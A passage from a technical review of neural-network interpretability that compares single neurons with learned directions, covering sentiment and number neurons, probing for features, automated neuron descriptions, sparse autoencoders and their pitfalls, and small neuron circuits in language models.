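| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 92.28% |
| All but the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 91.46% |

On SST, a classifier that uses only the sentiment neuron makes 39 per cent more errors than one that uses every unit. Removing the neuron makes almost no difference, so the other units must also carry information about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 neurons, and most did better on SST than the sentiment neuron alone.

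This refutes the strong claim, though it is still remarkable that one unit nearly matches a hundred. The result also doesn't show that the language model could do without the unit, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed it only from the classifier's input. The model itself was left intact, just as Thomas and French's decoder left the monkeys' neurons in place. In a recurrent network, other units may have received their information about sentiment from this unit a few steps earlier.

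In another test, they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence, and the accuracy of the classifier that used all units fell from 91.8 to 52.2 per cent. With "Terrible" it fell to 72.2 per cent. One extra word hardly affected accuracy on IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long, but ten extra words reduced it to between 50 and 53 per cent. Averaging each unit's value over the whole text, instead of taking its final value, largely removed the problem.

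Radford and colleagues described their unit as a running estimate of local sentiment, and this result fits that description. If the sentiment neuron behaves like the units as a whole, it detects the tone of the most recent text, which usually but not always matches the reviewer's verdict.

When Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the model, a sentiment neuron appeared again, this time with low values for positive reviews and high values for negative ones.

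### Singular and plural

In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb has to agree with "boy", although "cars" is closer. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied how an LSTM trained on Wikipedia gets this right. They counted the model as correct if it gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. Then they set each of the 1,300 hidden units to zero in turn and repeated the test.

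Two units stood out, one for plural subjects and one for singular subjects. In the table, a dash means accuracy fell by less than 10 per cent.

| Sentence | Intact network | Without the plural unit | Without the singular unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The boy greets… | 100% | – | – |
| The boy near the car greets… | 99.2% | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets… | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| The boys near the cars greet… | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
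| The boys near the car greet… | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |

When the two nouns differed in number, removing the relevant unit reduced the network's accuracy to chance, so the network had no backup for that unit. Removing any other single unit did not consistently have this effect.

Lakretz and colleagues also traced how the two number units keep their values. A third unit is active from the subject until the verb. Its unusually strong connections to both number units push their forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0. By the LSTM formula, the number units therefore keep the subject's number when other nouns appear before the verb. When the verb arrives, the third unit's activity drops, and the number units can take on new values.

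The network can still process simple sentences without either unit because it has a second mechanism. Ten other units track whether the most recent noun is singular or plural, which is enough when the subject is close to the verb. Removing all ten damaged performance on simple sentences significantly more than removing random sets of the same size. Similarly, in Bowers's memory experiments, localist units appeared only in networks that had to remember one item while others arrived.

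Lakretz and colleagues call the two number units grandmother cells. There is better evidence that the network uses these units than there is for nearly any other unit discussed so far, because the harm from removing one depends on the number of the subject, exactly as expected from the unit's label. It is less certain that they code only for number. Most of the test sentences came from a few templates filled from short word lists, so the experiments do not show what else in ordinary text might change the units' activity.

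### How many neurons a feature needs

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each neuron has one activation per token. The model's attention layers pass information from earlier tokens to later ones, so this activation may depend on everything before the token as well as on the token itself.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, studied seven such models, the largest of which had about 524,000 neurons. Nobody can inspect so many by hand, so they started from features instead. They collected texts with and without a feature, such as being in French, and trained a classifier, known as a probe, to detect the feature from the activations in one layer. The probe could use only *k* neurons:

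score = *w*₁*a*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*a*ₖ + *b*,

where a positive score means "feature present". As in Herbst and colleagues' later tests of mixture-of-experts models, the smaller the *k* a probe needs, the more concentrated the feature.

Choosing the neurons is the hard part, because a layer of 2,048 neurons contains about 1.4 billion sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues first discarded neurons whose average activity hardly differed between the two groups of texts. They then either used an exact search to find the best set, which is feasible for small *k*, or trained a larger probe and repeatedly dropped the neurons with the smallest weights.

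"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" tested more than 100 features. Some of the clearest single-neuron cases were context neurons, mainly in the middle layers. These respond to a property of a whole passage, such as being in French, being a US patent document or being written in the programming language Go. Many programming languages use the word "return", but one neuron responds to it only in Go code.

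Setting such a neuron to zero made the model worse at predicting the kind of text the neuron detected, but barely affected its predictions on other text. Removing one neuron increased the prediction error on French text by 8 per cent in the smallest model, which had about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2 per cent in the largest. Larger models may have several neurons with similar functions, like the three lighthouse detectors.

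Gurnee and colleagues make cautious claims about these neurons. The French neuron also responds to French names in English text, and many of the code neurons stop responding inside comments. Whether these are errors depends on what counts as French or as code. A neuron might also respond to something so rare that no sample of texts would reveal it.

### Phrases that share neurons

Gurnee and colleagues got a very different result when they probed for 21 two-word phrases such as "social security". A model benefits from detecting these pairs because each means something that neither word means alone. Many neurons distinguished a phrase almost perfectly from other combinations containing one of its words, but on a much wider range of text, each of these neurons responded to a large variety of unrelated phrases.

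Combinations of these neurons were much more specific than single neurons. Suppose three neurons each activate at 2 for "social security" and at up to 3 for many other phrases, but no other phrase activates more than one of the three. An activation of 2 in any one neuron is ambiguous, but the sum of the three is 6 for "social security" and at most 3 for anything else. Gurnee and colleagues found three real neurons in one layer whose sum separated the phrase nearly perfectly from everything else in their data. They believe this was the first example of superposition across neurons in a real language model.

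Phrases are well suited to superposition because only one two-word phrase can end at a given token. In the toy network with two features and one unit, sharing the unit caused errors only when both features were present at once, which cannot happen with these phrases. Gurnee and colleagues also found large input weights combined with strongly negative constants, mostly in the first quarter of the layers. Their theory predicts this combination for neurons in superposition.

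However, a rise in accuracy with *k* does not always indicate superposition. A probe for athletes might need many neurons because the model has a separate neuron for each sport. Or the feature might be a combination, such as "living female footballer", which requires one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for football. Neither case requires polysemantic neurons.

A probe can classify a feature accurately from a single neuron even if that neuron also responds to other things. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activity in the data. Most of the rest came from section headings, which were so rare among the negative examples that they hardly affected the score. Similarly, neurons that seemed to detect athletes in particular sports also responded to other words about the sport, except for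 the ice hockey neuron, which seemed to detect Canada instead.

Larger models concentrated features in fewer neurons on average, but not every feature followed this trend. For example, a small model may have one neuron for all words in capital letters, while a larger one may have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and emphasis in online posts, so a probe for capital letters would need more neurons in the larger model.

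### Neurons that follow position, and neurons that do nothing

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) describes further types, including dead neurons and n-gram neurons. Dead neurons never activate on any text in a large and varied sample. N-gram neurons respond to particular tokens or short sequences of tokens. Larger models have more specialised n-gram neurons, and those in each layer mostly respond to sequences that earlier layers do not cover.

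Positional neurons respond to where a token stands in the text. To find them, the researchers recorded whether each neuron was on or off at each of 2,048 positions in encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and computer code. They then calculated the mutual information between activity and position:

*I* = *H*(activity) − *H*(activity given position),

where *H* measures uncertainty. If knowing the position does not help to predict whether a neuron is on, *I* is zero. They called a neuron positional if *I* exceeded 0.05.

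This cut-off favours neurons that are on at many positions. A neuron that is on only at the first five positions depends entirely on position, but its *I* is only about 0.02 bits, because always guessing "off" would rarely be wrong. The cut-off may therefore miss some of the neurons that first prompted the study of position, which activate only at the first few tokens.

A positional neuron responds to a token's position in the text. It would look polysemantic to anyone who read only the texts that activate it, since they might include a recipe, a proof and a news report. A neuron that seems dead might detect something too rare to appear in the sample.

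The sentiment neuron reappeared when the model was retrained, and Lakretz and colleagues replicated their key findings in networks trained from different random starting weights. Such consistency seems to be less common in transformers. In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from different random starts and found that only a few per cent of neurons were "universal", meaning that each had a close counterpart in the other models.

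### Descriptions written by another model

Probing finds only features that a researcher thought to test. In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI instead used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Given texts that strongly activated a neuron, GPT-4 wrote a short description of it. A second copy of GPT-4 then used only that description to predict the neuron's activation at each token of new text. Each description's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for useless ones. The average score was 0.151, so a typical description explained very little of a neuron's activity.

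Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, a report from the research group Transluce, improved this method and applied it to all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neurons in this model can have negative activations, so each received two descriptions. In one neuron, for example, the two extremes correspond to the west and the east coast of the United States. The procedure had four steps:

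1. Find the texts that activate the neuron most strongly in a large collection of web pages and conversations.
2. Show 10 to 20 of them to a language model, with the most active tokens marked, and have it write a description. Repeat this 25 times with different selections.
3. Have a second model, trained for the purpose, predict the neuron's activations on new texts from each description.
4. Keep the description whose predictions correlate best with the real activations.

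Most descriptions are poor, so it helps to write many. For one neuron, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01 and "tokens with specific capitalized letters" scored 0.28, while a description listing word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The whole project cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

Choi and colleagues compared the automatic descriptions with those of a human expert on 100 randomly chosen neurons.

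| Model that predicts the activations | Automatic descriptions | Human descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained for the purpose | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Larger model with instructions only | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The first row favors the automatic descriptions because the predicting model had learned from descriptions of the same kind. The automatic descriptions still have a small lead in the second row, which avoids this problem. But each was the best of 25 attempts, while the expert, who was one of the researchers, wrote about three per neuron and spent less than four minutes on each. The comparison shows that the method is about as good as a quick human effort.

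The drop from 0.61 to 0.38 matters more than the gap between human and machine because it shows that the score depends heavily on the model that makes the predictions. Both rows use the same descriptions and neurons. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that training this model may teach it patterns that a human reader of the descriptions would not recognise.

### The interpretability illusion

These scores also depend on which texts the researchers use. Choi and colleagues tested each description on 20 strongly activating texts and five random ones. They included the random texts to penalise descriptions that are too broad. Suppose a description is too broad because it also covers 2 per cent of ordinary texts that do not activate the neuron. The chance that five random texts include at least one of these is

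1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10 per cent,

so nine times out of ten the random texts provide no evidence of the mistake. A second meaning that produces only moderate activity is even harder to detect, because it may not appear in either group. Correlation was one of the five measures that passed both of Oikarinen and colleagues' tests, but here the sample consists mostly of extreme cases.

Choi and colleagues found that some neurons whose descriptions were about the Bible were active in unrelated texts. They also noticed that the activations that affect a model's behaviour are sometimes much weaker than those in the strongest examples.

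In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, an early transformer. The sentences that most activated a neuron seemed to share a clear theme in one collection of texts, but a different theme in another. A researcher who looked at only one collection would have confidently given the neuron an incomplete label.

One neuron in Gurnee and colleagues' study responds to "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other unrelated phrases. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, however, 16 of its 20 strongest activations come from German words that begin with "Schönhe", so anyone who looked only at those 20 would probably call it a detector for a German word.

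A larger collection of texts can make this illusion worse. Suppose a neuron responds to 100 phrases, each with a slightly different strength. In a small sample, the strongest phrase might appear only once or twice, so the top 20 examples would contain a mixture of phrases. In a sample that includes the strongest phrase at least 20 times, that phrase can fill all 20 places, and the neuron looks monosemantic.

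In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested the GPT-4 descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons more directly. They checked whether each neuron activated for all texts that mention the described concept and for no others, and whether changing the neuron's activity affected how the model handled that concept. Even the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts described. The lack of causal effect is less surprising than the error rates, because a description based on the texts that activate a neuron need not mention what the neuron contributes to the output, as Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron showed.

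### Several labels for one neuron

A neuron that responds to several things can be given several descriptions. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) take 1,000 texts from the top 1 per cent of a neuron's activations, spread evenly over that range, and sort them into five groups by similarity of meaning. A language model then labels each group, and another model writes ten texts that fit each label. The label's score is the probability that one of these texts activates the neuron more than a random text does, which averages 0.5 for a useless label.

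The best of the five labels scored 0.85 on average for neurons in GPT-2 XL, compared with 0.64 for the single descriptions by Bills and colleagues. The best label scored 0.71 for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Picking the best of five labels gives PRISM an advantage. With only ten texts per label, the score of a useless label varies by chance by about 0.09 around 0.5, so the best of five useless and independent labels would score about 0.61. The 0.85 for GPT-2 XL is far above this, so at least one of the labels usually fits, but the 0.71 for Llama is less impressive. The average over all five labels was 0.65 for GPT-2 XL, about the same as for the single descriptions, and 0.52 for Llama, barely better than guessing. Most of the extra labels for Llama's neurons therefore seem to describe the sorted texts better than they describe the neurons.

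PRISM gives every neuron five labels, even a neuron with only one meaning. Kopf and colleagues measure polysemanticity by how much these labels differ. They found that one GPT-2 XL neuron, which OpenAI had listed as possibly monosemantic, received several unrelated labels. In a study with seven people and eight units, human ratings broadly agreed with this measure. However, PRISM ranks texts of up to 512 tokens by the neuron's average activation across the whole text. A strong response to one word hardly changes that average in a long text, so the method probably suits context neurons better than neurons that detect single words or phrases.

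*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of descriptions per neuron vary. A language model writes several broad descriptions of a neuron, splits them into single conditions and groups similar conditions. It then rewrites one description from each group up to five times, keeping changes that improve predictions of the neuron's activity. Rewriting raised the average correlation by 0.05 to 0.10.

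The reported average is 4.5 to 5.5 concepts per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in two smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. These averages cover only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers per model, and such neurons are probably less specific than most.

The examples also suggest that Liu and colleagues' method counts some concepts more than once. Choi and colleagues' method described one Llama neuron as responding to the names of certain American university towns, such as Corvallis, Stillwater and Rolla. Liu and colleagues give the same neuron three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns known for a particular institution or event, and the names of any towns in the world. Rolla is a university town, so these are three guesses about how broad one concept is.

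Another neuron has six final descriptions, three of which concern the symbols or lines that begin comments in computer code. One of the original descriptions linked it to words such as "calculate" and "compute", but none of the final six mentions calculation. The number of descriptions therefore partly reflects how much the describing model's guesses vary. The count is not comparable with Cammarata's estimate that about 90 per cent of neuron poles in a larger Qwen model have one main function, because he would presumably have counted the towns as one function.

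## Should we interpret single neurons or learned directions?

Gurnee and colleagues found that the sum of three neurons' activations separated "social security" from nearly everything else, though no single neuron represented the phrase. Such a sum is a direction in the network's activation space. If most of a network's features lie along such directions, a list of what each neuron responds to will be hard to interpret however carefully researchers compile it, and they should look for the directions instead.

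In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that produced the highest values on single hidden units with those that produced the highest values on directions with random weights. Each set of images seemed to share some property, and the units' sets looked no more coherent than the random directions' sets. They concluded that the layer as a whole, rather than single units, carries the meaning.

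Another explanation is that the test was too easy, since people can find something in common among a few images chosen in almost any way. Zhou and colleagues found that ablating a unit did more damage to the worst-affected class than removing a random direction, which suggests that units are special to some degree. Even if units were no better than random directions, researchers would still need a way to find directions better than either.

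### How a sparse autoencoder works

The best-known method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied it to a small transformer with one layer of 512 feed-forward neurons. One of these neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests.

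An SAE has a dictionary of *m* directions, *d*₁ to *d*ₘ. Each is a list with one weight per neuron, scaled to length 1. For each token, the SAE takes the list *x* of the layer's activations and processes it as follows:

1. It calculates a strength for every direction, *f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · (*x* − *b*) + *c*ᵢ), where *e*ᵢ is a list of weights, *b* a list of constants and *c*ᵢ a single constant. The ReLU sets negative strengths to zero.
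2. It rebuilds the activity from the directions, *x*′ = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ.
3. During training, it adjusts its weights and constants to reduce the loss

loss = |*x* − *x*′|² + *λ*(*f*₁ + … + *f*ₘ).

The first term is the squared difference between the real and rebuilt activity. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the directions, weighted by *λ*.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The neurons' activations are 3 and 4, and *b* is zero. The SAE can rebuild them exactly with strengths 3, 4 and 0, or with strengths 0, 0 and 5. The penalty is 7*λ* for the first and 5*λ* for the second, so training favours the explanation with one active direction. That explanation would be wrong if the network had combined the first two features. This ambiguity is another case of the superposition catastrophe, and the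 SAE's penalty resolves it on the assumption that few features are present.

Without such an assumption, the task would be impossible, because infinitely many sets of strengths for the 4,096 directions in the dictionary Bricken and colleagues concentrated on can produce the same 512 activations. More powerful algorithms exist for finding the sparsest set, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might recover features that the network itself cannot read out, whereas an SAE does roughly the same kind of calculation as a feed-forward block. An SAE is also practical at a large scale, and they trained theirs on 8 billion lists of activations. Some directions stopped being active during training, so they periodically reset them to cover activity that the SAE was rebuilding badly.

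### Do people find directions clearer than neurons?

One of the researchers rated 162 neurons and directions using examples from across each one's range of activity, and found the directions much easier to interpret. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues, also at the AI company Anthropic, reported a similar advantage for SAE directions in Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model.

Ratings from a single member of the research team are weak evidence. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test on image networks in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. The revised version of March 2026 reports three experiments with 481 participants. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or a direction, along with nine contrasting images, and then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. The choice is easy if the first nine share an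 obvious pattern, and someone who sees no pattern has a 50% chance of being right.

Colin and colleagues borrowed the design of their first experiment from earlier studies and noticed a flaw in it. If the contrasting images show monkeys and so does one of the two further images, a participant can rule out that image without recognising the pattern. In the other two experiments, they chose contrasting images of similar subjects where possible.

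If participants recognise the pattern in a share *k* of the trials and guess in the rest, their accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. The last two columns give estimates of *k* from this formula.

| Experiment | Neurons, accuracy | Directions, accuracy | Neurons, pattern recognised | Directions, pattern recognised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, original design | 78.8% | 83.5% | 58% | 67% |
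| ResNet-50, similar subjects | 76.2% | 85.1% | 52% | 70% |
| VGG-16, similar subjects | 77.1% | 81.5% | 54% | 63% |

Directions had a consistent advantage over neurons, especially in deeper layers. But people also did well with neurons, seeing the pattern in more than half the trials.

Colin and colleagues found the directions with non-negative matrix factorization, a method related to SAEs that allows only positive strengths and positive weights. They chose it instead of an SAE partly because an SAE can learn directions that point to negative activity, which a layer with ReLUs cannot produce.

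How Colin and colleagues chose the directions matters more for the comparison. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most, split the layer's activity on those images into ten directions, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. If the neuron responds to both cats and cars, one of the ten directions might cover only the cats. Its images would then look more alike than the neuron's, whether or not the network treats them as a group. They also estimated how sensitive the network's output is to each direction and found it at least as sensitive to the directions as to the neurons, which partly addresses this problem. They say that future work should test directions learned from a layer's full activity. The study is good evidence that directions can separate a neuron's mixed responses, but not that a dictionary of directions learned from a whole layer would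 be equally clear.

They also measured how close each direction lies to a single neuron. In a layer with *p* neurons, the index for a direction *d* is

(√*p* − |*d*|₁ / |*d*|₂) / (√*p* − 1),

where |*d*|₁ is the sum of the weights and |*d*|₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The index is 1 for a single neuron and 0 for a direction with equal weights on every neuron. The average was 0.40 in ResNet-50 and 0.45 in VGG-16. In a layer of 512 neurons, a score of 0.40 would correspond to a direction with equal weights on about 195 of them. Colin and colleagues read the lower score as a sign of more superposition in ResNet-50. A direction can also involve many neurons because those neurons respond to related things, however, so the index does not show that a layer stores more features than it has neurons.

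The two networks were about equally interpretable when people judged neurons, but ResNet-50 was more interpretable when they judged directions. Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that larger image networks are no more interpretable than smaller ones was based only on neurons, so it might not hold for directions.

### A theoretical argument for directions

Experiments like these show that some directions are clear without explaining why features should lie along directions at all. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, combine three lines of research into an explanation:

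- Identifiability theory says that a network trained to classify represents the features behind its data up to linear mixing. Each unit is then a weighted sum of features.
- Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, says when one can undo such mixing because few features are present at a time.
- Tests with people check the result, because nobody has a list of the true features to compare it with.

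Their earlier version, *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), illustrates the first step with three pictures: an elephant, a pink ball, and an elephant with a pink ball. Adding a vision transformer's activity for the first two pictures gives approximately its activity for the third, whereas adding their pixels would give a double exposure. Subtracting the activity for "ball" from the activity for "pink ball" gives a direction for "pink", and adding that direction to the activity for "elephant" gives approximately the activity for "pink elephant".

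If features add up in this way, it makes sense to look for directions. The theory also gives no reason to expect any feature to have its own unit, because a network could mix features in many ways and classify equally well.

But the proof makes the strong assumptions that the features determine the data through a reversible process and that training has found the best possible solution. Also, if a network has fewer units than there are features, some different combinations of features must produce the same activity. One can then recover the features from the activity only if most combinations never occur, which is why the framework needs its second step.

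Finally, the argument allows features to be mixed but does not show that they are mixed in a given layer. Features are more likely to line up with single units in layers that have a privileged basis, such as those with a ReLU, so the argument is weaker for feed-forward neurons than for parts of a network without a privileged basis.

Klindt and colleagues also review older evidence from word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers. In a word intrusion test, people try to pick out the word that does not belong among several that score highly on one of these numbers. In 2012 a sparse method raised precision on such a test from 46 to 92 per cent, and in 2015 another raised average accuracy from 57 to 71 per cent. These gains predate SAEs for language models by about a decade.

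### What an SAE leaves out and splits up

An SAE never rebuilds a layer's activity exactly. Part of the error comes from the loss itself. Suppose the real activity is 5 along one direction and zero otherwise. The SAE minimises

(5 − *f*)² + *λf*,

which is smallest when *f* = 5 − *λ*/2. With *λ* = 0.4, the SAE reports a strength of 4.8 and leaves an error of 0.2. Some newer SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* strongest directions for each token. But they still miss any activity that no combination of a few directions in the dictionary can match.

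The SAE's reconstruction error makes it harder to trace a computation through the network, because later layers use the real activity and not the SAE's version of it. Researchers often include the error as an extra node in their diagrams, so an explanation may depend on a list of numbers that nobody can interpret.

The number of directions is also arbitrary. When researchers enlarge a dictionary, one direction is often replaced by several narrower ones, an effect called feature splitting. A small dictionary might have one direction for university towns, while a larger one might have separate directions for Corvallis, Stillwater and Rolla. Plaut and McClelland raised the same problem for localist units, using kinds of toast as their example. Both dictionaries may be right, so researchers can't count a network's features by counting directions.

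Feature absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, is more serious because it makes a direction misleading. Suppose a model has one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". Their directions are perpendicular, and each has a strength of 1 whenever "short" appears. An SAE with these two directions has a penalty of 2*λ* for that word. A single direction halfway between them can represent the same activity with a strength of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41*λ*. Training therefore favours a "short" direction that includes the information about the letter S, while the general S direction stays at zero for that word.

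A researcher who examines the general direction will see that it responds to many words beginning with S and few other words. But it misses "short", and may miss other common S words for the same reason. The sparsity penalty that makes the directions readable also causes these misses.

### Clear directions in random networks

An SAE might also produce readable directions from a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights.

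Heap and colleagues scored 100 directions from each SAE using automatic descriptions, as others had done for neurons. Using only the description, a language model classified whether the highlighted tokens in a text were those that activated the direction. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were often similar. The SAEs also reconstructed the activity of random networks about as accurately as that of trained ones.

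In a different control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding, the list of numbers with which a word enters the model, with new random numbers every time the token appeared. The scores fell to about chance, which helps explain the high scores in ordinary random networks. In those networks, "Tuesday" enters with the same numbers every time, and random layers turn similar inputs into similar activity. An SAE can therefore find a direction that detects "Tuesday" in the text, and a description of that direction will score highly even though the network did not learn to represent the word.

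Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each direction in trained and random models. In trained models, directions in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if the directions depended more on meaning than on spelling. In random models, most directions responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth.

So a high average score shows neither that an SAE has found features the network learned nor that the directions in trained networks are artefacts. A single direction can still pass a stricter test, for example if changing its strength changes the output as its description predicts. Bricken and colleagues had found that scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, and Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for their smaller random models. Comparison with a random model matters most for large models,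 where researchers rely most on automatic scores.

### Tracing a computation through neurons

SAEs became popular partly because researchers believed that explanations using neurons would need far too many of them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons put neurons at an unfair disadvantage. The team works at Stanford University and Transluce, which described all the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

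They used the task on which Lakretz and colleagues had found two number units in an LSTM: choosing between singular and plural verbs, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They looked for a circuit, a small set of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that could do the task when they set every other feed-forward neuron to its average. Let *s* be how much the model prefers the right verb to the wrong one. They measured

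faithfulness = (*s* with only the circuit intact − *s* with all neurons at their averages) / (*s* of the intact model − *s* with all neurons at their averages).

If *s* is 6 in the intact model, 1 with all neurons at their averages and 5.8 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 4.8 / 5 = 0.96. They also set the circuit's neurons to their averages and left the other neurons unchanged. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the same ratio should then be 0.

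About 200 of 458,752 neurons came close to ideal values on both tests, roughly as few as Arora and colleagues needed when they used SAE directions. They count a neuron at two tokens as two neurons, so the number of separate neurons may be smaller.

Two changes to the usual method produced this result. The first was to measure neuron activations inside each feed-forward block instead of the block's outputs. Each block in this model calculates 14,336 activations, one per neuron, then uses a table of weights called the down-projection to turn them into 4,096 output numbers. Each output is a weighted sum of all the activations, so one active neuron changes nearly all the outputs. If researchers can only keep or remove outputs, they may need to keep thousands to preserve the effect of a single neuron.

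Earlier comparisons treated the outputs of the MLP's down-projection as the "neurons". Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before the down-projection and found circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest that the activations work better because they form a privileged basis and the outputs do not.

The second change is in how researchers choose the neurons. Ablating every neuron separately would take hundreds of thousands of runs for one sentence, so they estimate each neuron's effect from how much a small change in it would change the output. If the estimates are poor, they add useless neurons to the circuit before useful ones, and the circuit looks larger than it needs to be.

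The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the slopes at several points between two inputs, such as "The parents" and "The parent". Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same output for the given input. For example, one function in Llama multiplies its input *z* by a factor *σ*(*z*) between 0 and 1. At *z* = 2 the factor is 0.88, so the output is 1.76. The ordinary slope there is 1.09, and multiplying it by the input gives 2.18, which overstates the contribution. RelP holds the factor fixed at 0.88, so its estimate matches the output, 1.76. Where the model multiplies two signals, RelP halves the slope for each to avoid counting their product twice. Arora and colleagues used this simplified model only to choose the neurons, and ran the final tests on the original.

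The attention layers still worked during the test, and each neuron set to its average over sentences of this kind still made the contribution common to all of them. The 200 neurons therefore carry the difference between singular and plural, but they are not enough to produce a grammatical sentence on their own.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 influential neurons for this example and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into groups that seemed to represent Dallas, Texas or the need to name a capital. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. One neuron, described as responding to "is" in statements about state capitals, had a strong effect in most of their 50 questions. Changing its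 activity was enough to make the model answer with the state instead of the capital.

### Groups of neurons that work together

Researchers chose both the verb task and the state capitals task in advance. Shilov and colleagues, who found the group of 42 neurons for multiplication, wanted to know how common such small groups are in ordinary text. They ran 10 million passages through Llama-3.1-8B and estimated which neurons most influenced the prediction at the end of each. They then linked neurons that were influential together more often than expected by chance, and used a standard algorithm to divide the network of links into groups.

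To test the groups on new passages, they measured how far an ablation moved the model's predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the intact model is certain of the next word and the ablation reduces that word's probability to *q*, the divergence is −ln *q*. A group of at most 128 neurons explained a layer's contribution to a prediction if it passed three tests:

- Removing the group changed the prediction by at least 0.7, which corresponds to a certain word falling to a probability of 50 per cent or less.
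- Keeping the group and removing nearly all the other neurons in the layer changed it by at most 0.2, or 82 per cent.
- Removing nearly all the neurons in the layer, including the group, changed it by at least 0.7.

The last test is necessary because the model can often do without a layer's neurons, in which case any group would pass the second test for that layer.

Groups explained the contribution of at least one layer for 10.3 per cent of the passages, of at least four layers for 8.7 per cent, and of at least twelve for 3.3 per cent. Shilov and colleagues compare the first figure with a random baseline of 3 per cent, for which they shuffled neurons between groups but kept each group's size and layers. The baseline comes from a smaller run, where the real groups explained 9.94 per cent and the shuffled ones 2.91 per cent. Small groups of neurons therefore explain part of the computation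 for a minority of predictions, and shuffled groups would also have explained some of those. The true share could be higher, because the method may miss groups that are rare in the data or depend on earlier tokens.

The best-studied group has six neurons, each in a different layer, and makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". Shilov and colleagues first removed nearly all the other neurons in those six layers, then removed members of the group in every combination. The last column converts each divergence into the probability the model would still give a word that it had previously given a probability of 1.

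| Members of the "an" group left in place | Mean KL divergence | Equivalent probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All six | 0.06 | 94% |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 | 93–94% |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 | 52% |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 | 11% |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 | 51% |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 | 93% |
| None | 4.56 | 1% |

Like the three lighthouse detectors, these neurons can replace one another. The neuron in layer 14 has the largest effect on its own, yet removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. By contrast, in a group that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

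### Few neurons, or one meaning per neuron?

These results are not evidence that neurons are localist, because a computation can use few neurons even if none of them stands for only one thing. In the ten-unit code from the beginning, every object activates only two units, but every unit helps represent nine objects. If we replace the objects with computations, each computation uses only two neurons, but each neuron takes part in nine computations. Conversely, a model might combine thousands of neurons, each with one meaning, to judge whether an essay is persuasive.

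Bricken and colleagues give an extreme example of a small circuit with an ambiguous neuron. A network has one neuron, which is either on or off. Exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, is present at a time, and each requires a different next word. The loss is −ln of the probability that the network gives to the right word. If the neuron is on only for A, the network is always right about A and has to guess between three words otherwise, so the average loss is

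¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82.

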